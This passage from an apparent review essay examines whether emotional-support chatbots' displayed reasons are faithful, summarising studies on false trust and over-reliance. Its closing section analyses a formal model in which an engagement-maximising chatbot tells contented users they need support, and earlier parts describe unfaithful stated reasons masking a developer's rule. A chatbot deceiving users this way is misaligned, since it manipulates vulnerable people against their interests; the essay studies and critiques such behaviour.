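The researchers say they don't know whether participants found the thoughts authentic, kept reading them or took them to represent the system's internal states. They warn that showing the thoughts could lead people to overestimate the chatbot's emotional intelligence, and recommend wording that avoids claims of actual emotional states. Following that advice would require changing their own prompt, which asked for phrases like "I feel..." and "This makes me...".

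### Why perceived empathy cannot reveal faithfulness

On the same empathy scale, displaying emotional text raised the score by 9.8 points on average in one experiment and 9.5 points at the median in the other. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the conversations, models and displays all differed. But the American participants gave higher ratings even though the displayed text could not have influenced the reply, so a rise in perceived empathy is at most evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

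A more direct comparison would show some users the reason the chatbot generated before its reply and others an equally polished reason from a different process. Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024, outside emotional support. According to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people who saw responses one at a time found those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

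People also respond to how a chatbot words its reasoning. *Chatbot Agents Displaying Non-factive Reasoning Enhance Expectation Confirmation* (Göldi and Rietsche, 2024) reports three studies with 280 participants that tested displays presenting reasoning as belief instead of knowledge. *Watching AI Think* gives the example "I believe that the user stated...", next to a brain icon. The displays increased expectation confirmation, the sense that the chatbot had behaved as expected.

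This seems at odds with the broken expectations in the American experiment. The results may differ because Göldi and Rietsche studied chatbots that generate intermediate text before answering, so the answers were more likely to fit what users had read. But users who feel afterwards that a chatbot behaved as expected may not have been able to predict its behaviour, since people can easily feel that they predicted something when they didn't.

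### Whether reasons help people judge an answer

Feeling understood benefits a user, especially on a bad day. But neither experiment on emotional support tested whether the displayed text helped users predict the chatbot, notice when it misread them, or decide when to rely on it. The best evidence on whether such text helps in these ways comes from tasks with right answers.

Palod and colleagues gave people hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. One group saw only the answers, and the other four also saw explanations. GPT-4o-mini summarized R1's reasoning for one of these four groups, and another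 DeepSeek model, V3, wrote post-hoc arguments for two others.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | not applicable |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
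| Post-hoc argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

The last column is the most relevant to faithfulness. People were most likely to say that an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer when they saw the one-sided post-hoc argument. A different model wrote that argument after R1 had answered, so it couldn't have contributed to the answer. People were least likely to say this about R1's own reasoning, which could have contributed. That reasoning may not be faithful either, but people evidently didn't judge "how the AI reached its answer" by where the explanation came from.

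Finding the reasoning helpful could also make people less critical. When participants found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and correctly judged 56% of them. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and correctly judged 67%. They may have found the reasoning unhelpful when it was visibly confused, and that confusion would have been a useful warning.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and post-hoc explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanations improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures support something milder. The paper defines false trust as

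false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

By this measure, the group that saw no explanation did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% for two-sided explanations and 41.9% for raw reasoning. Raw reasoning led people to accept more right answers and almost exactly the same number of wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Two-sided explanations looked best overall, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

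*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025; XAI is short for explainable AI) gives stronger evidence of over-reliance, from a study of loan decisions. The 306 participants first decided on their own whether each of ten applicants was creditworthy. They then saw the advice of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could change their decisions. A control group saw only the advice. Others could also explore explanations on a dashboard, through a scripted chatbot or through a chatbot built on GPT-4.

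Two measures separate good reliance from bad:

good reliance on the AI = wrong first decisions corrected by following right advice / all wrong first decisions that met right advice

good reliance on oneself = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right first decisions that met wrong advice

Good reliance on oneself averaged 0.57 with advice alone, 0.29 with the dashboard, 0.23 with the basic scripted chatbot and 0.11 with the GPT-4 chatbot. People who were right at first and could discuss the advice with GPT-4 nearly always gave up their answer when the AI was wrong. Good reliance on the AI rose significantly only with the basic scripted chatbot, from 0.35 to 0.60. These effects roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

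The GPT-4 group also did worst on an objective test of which features mattered most to the loan model. They spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the control group, so they can't simply have skipped the explanations. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have explored an explanation overestimate how well they understand the system.

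The explanations in this study came from standard methods for analysing a model's predictions, such as scoring how much each feature contributed, and were not generated by the loan model itself. Over-reliance can therefore occur even when explanations are technically connected to the decision, so making a chatbot's reasons more faithful might not prevent it.

Explanations don't always change reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared feature-based, example-based and combined explanations, and found no evidence that any of them improved any form of reliance over advice alone. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2025 study of general-knowledge questions by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong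 ones. If the same is true of emotional support, a user who notices that a chatbot said it would offer empathy but gave a to-do list may be better protected than one who sees no inconsistency.

### Trust and what users can check

In the conceptual article *Why we believe chatbots*, Jaidka and Cai (2026) define trust in a chatbot as willingness to accept and act on its output without independently verifying it. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is calibrated when it matches how accurate and verifiable the output is, so a display that raises trust is an improvement only for users who had trusted the chatbot too little.

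Jaidka and Cai also warn that people may not check, even when designers give them a way to. They cite a tracking study of 900 American adults, in which people who saw an AI-generated summary clicked on one of its sources in only 1% of visits. They add that even careful users may choose reassurance over rigour in emotionally sensitive moments, when people are most likely to turn to an emotional chatbot.

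Emotional support differs from loans and exam problems in which parts of an explanation the user can check. If a chatbot says "I held back advice because you have just lost your dog", the user knows that the dog died but can't check whether that is why the chatbot held back advice. If the chatbot is right about the grief, the user may reasonably feel understood, and then believe the stated reason without any evidence for it.

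People might also hold on to their own view more firmly when judging their own feelings than when judging a stranger's loan. Or they might be easier to sway, because feelings can be vague and a confident description is appealing. We can't tell which from the loan study.

Several outcomes remain untested in the emotional support studies covered here:

- whether users who read a chatbot's reasons can predict what it will do next, for example whether it will give advice about a printer
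- whether they notice and correct misreadings more often
- whether they follow good suggestions and reject bad ones
- whether they feel better later, and whether any benefit lasts beyond one short conversation

*Watching AI Think* asked participants how the reply had affected their willingness to follow its suggestion, and some said the empathy made them more willing. But the researchers didn't check whether anyone followed a suggestion or whether the suggestions were good.

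Researchers could fill much of this gap with an experiment in which the chatbot deliberately misreads some users in a harmless way, such as treating mild annoyance as sadness. They would compare how often users object with and without a stated reason. They could also vary the correctness and tone of the reasons, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) did with reasoning to test whether trust depends on correctness or delivery. This would be especially useful for a supportive chatbot, which says nearly everything in a warm tone.

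### The case for showing reasons, and the case against

The best argument for showing a reason is that the user can correct it. Without a stated reason, the user whose dog died and whose boss wants a report by five sees only condolences, and may conclude that the chatbot is useless with practical problems. If the chatbot says it held back advice because of the dog's death, the user can reply that they will grieve tonight and need help with the report now.

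Clinicians might benefit too. In their review, Sarkar and colleagues argue that mental-health chatbots should give explanations with traceable links to real definitions, such as a link from a chatbot's question to the matching item on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. A professional could check such a link without knowing the model's internals. The review includes no test of whether patients or clinicians make better decisions with this design.

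If a chatbot states how it has read a user's message, the user can correct a misreading, but the correction changes the chatbot's behaviour only if the behaviour depends on that reading. Suppose the developer has forbidden advice altogether, not just in first replies. The user explains that the deadline matters more than the grief, and the chatbot still gives no advice. The user may then explain again, or assume that they explained it badly, when the developer's rule would have blocked advice whatever they said. Letting users correct misreadings was supposed to justify showing them the reasons, but an unfaithful reason can lead them to correct something that didn't affect the reply.

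It can also win trust that the chatbot hasn't earned. Imagine the rule covers only first replies, and the user accepts the considerate-sounding explanation about the dog. A month later, they start a new conversation about a landlord who wants them out by Friday. The chatbot again sympathizes and gives no advice. The user remembers being told that it holds back advice when somebody needs comfort first, and concludes that the practical problem can wait. If the chatbot had stated its real rule, the user would have known to ask again or look elsewhere.

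Chatbots can get some of the benefit without claiming to explain their replies. For example, a chatbot can invite the same correction by asking, "Would you rather talk about your dog or work out what to do about the report?" The exam results suggest that a two-sided statement, such as "This sounds like grief, though you may be angrier with your boss than I've assumed", might also help. The experiments above did not compare either approach with a stated reason.

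### A formal model of exaggerated need

Unfaithful reasons could also serve a company's interests. Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026) use a mathematical model to study what a chatbot would tell users about their emotional state if its developer cared only about keeping them talking. They describe their paper, *Sweet Little Lies*, as research in progress. It mentions Replika and Character.ai as examples of emotional support chatbots but contains no data on how any real product behaves.

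In the model, a user needs support with probability *p*, and the chatbot knows whether they do. The user doesn't know, and stays in the conversation only if the probability that they need support is at least *x*. They gain 1 − *x* from staying when they need support, *x* from leaving when they don't, and nothing otherwise. The chatbot gains 1 whenever the user stays.

If *p* is below *x*, a user who hears nothing will leave. The chatbot's best policy is then to tell everyone who needs support that they need it, and to tell people who don't need it the same thing with probability

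τ = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *x*) / *x*]

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *x* is 0.6, so τ is about 0.29. Out of 100 users, the chatbot tells all 30 who need support that they need it, and also tells 20 of the 70 who don't. Of the 50 who get this message, 60% need support, which is just enough to make staying worthwhile. The chatbot keeps all 50, whereas an honest one would keep 30.

Users get an average payoff of 0.42 from either this deceptive chatbot or one that gives no information. An honest chatbot would give them 0.54, because the 30 who need support would stay and the other 70 would leave. In general, the deception lowers users' expected payoff by *p*(1 − *x*) compared with honesty. Pahuja and colleagues emphasize that the deception doesn't reduce users' expected payoff, which is true only in comparison with a chatbot that gives no information. They overlook the comparison with honesty because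 they assume that users would never engage with a truthful chatbot, but by the paper's own payoffs, a user truthfully told that they needed support would stay.

In the model, users' self-knowledge also limits how often the chatbot can mislead them. Suppose each user's own impression of whether they need support is right with probability α. To convince even those who feel fine, the chatbot has to multiply its rate of exaggeration by (1 − α)/α. If users' impressions are right three times out of four, this factor is one third, and the chatbot can mislead only about 7 of the 70 instead of 20. The paper states that users' payoff stays the same, but by its definitions the payoff in this example rises from 0.42 to 0.50, since fewer people waste their time.

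The model's users know how often the chatbot exaggerates and update their beliefs perfectly, whereas real users know neither the policy nor the odds. Real chatbots often misread people, so they couldn't carry out the policy reliably even if a developer wanted them to. Companies also have reasons, such as reputation and regulation, to care about more than engagement.

Still, the model gives a clear example of what an unfaithful reason could hide. A chatbot that followed this policy might tell a contented user, "I'm checking in because you seem to be struggling." The statement would be wrong about the user and would hide the real reason for the message, which is to keep them talking. A user who knows they are fine could reject the claim. That protection disappears as α approaches one half, the value for a user who has no idea how they are doing and has asked the chatbot to tell them.
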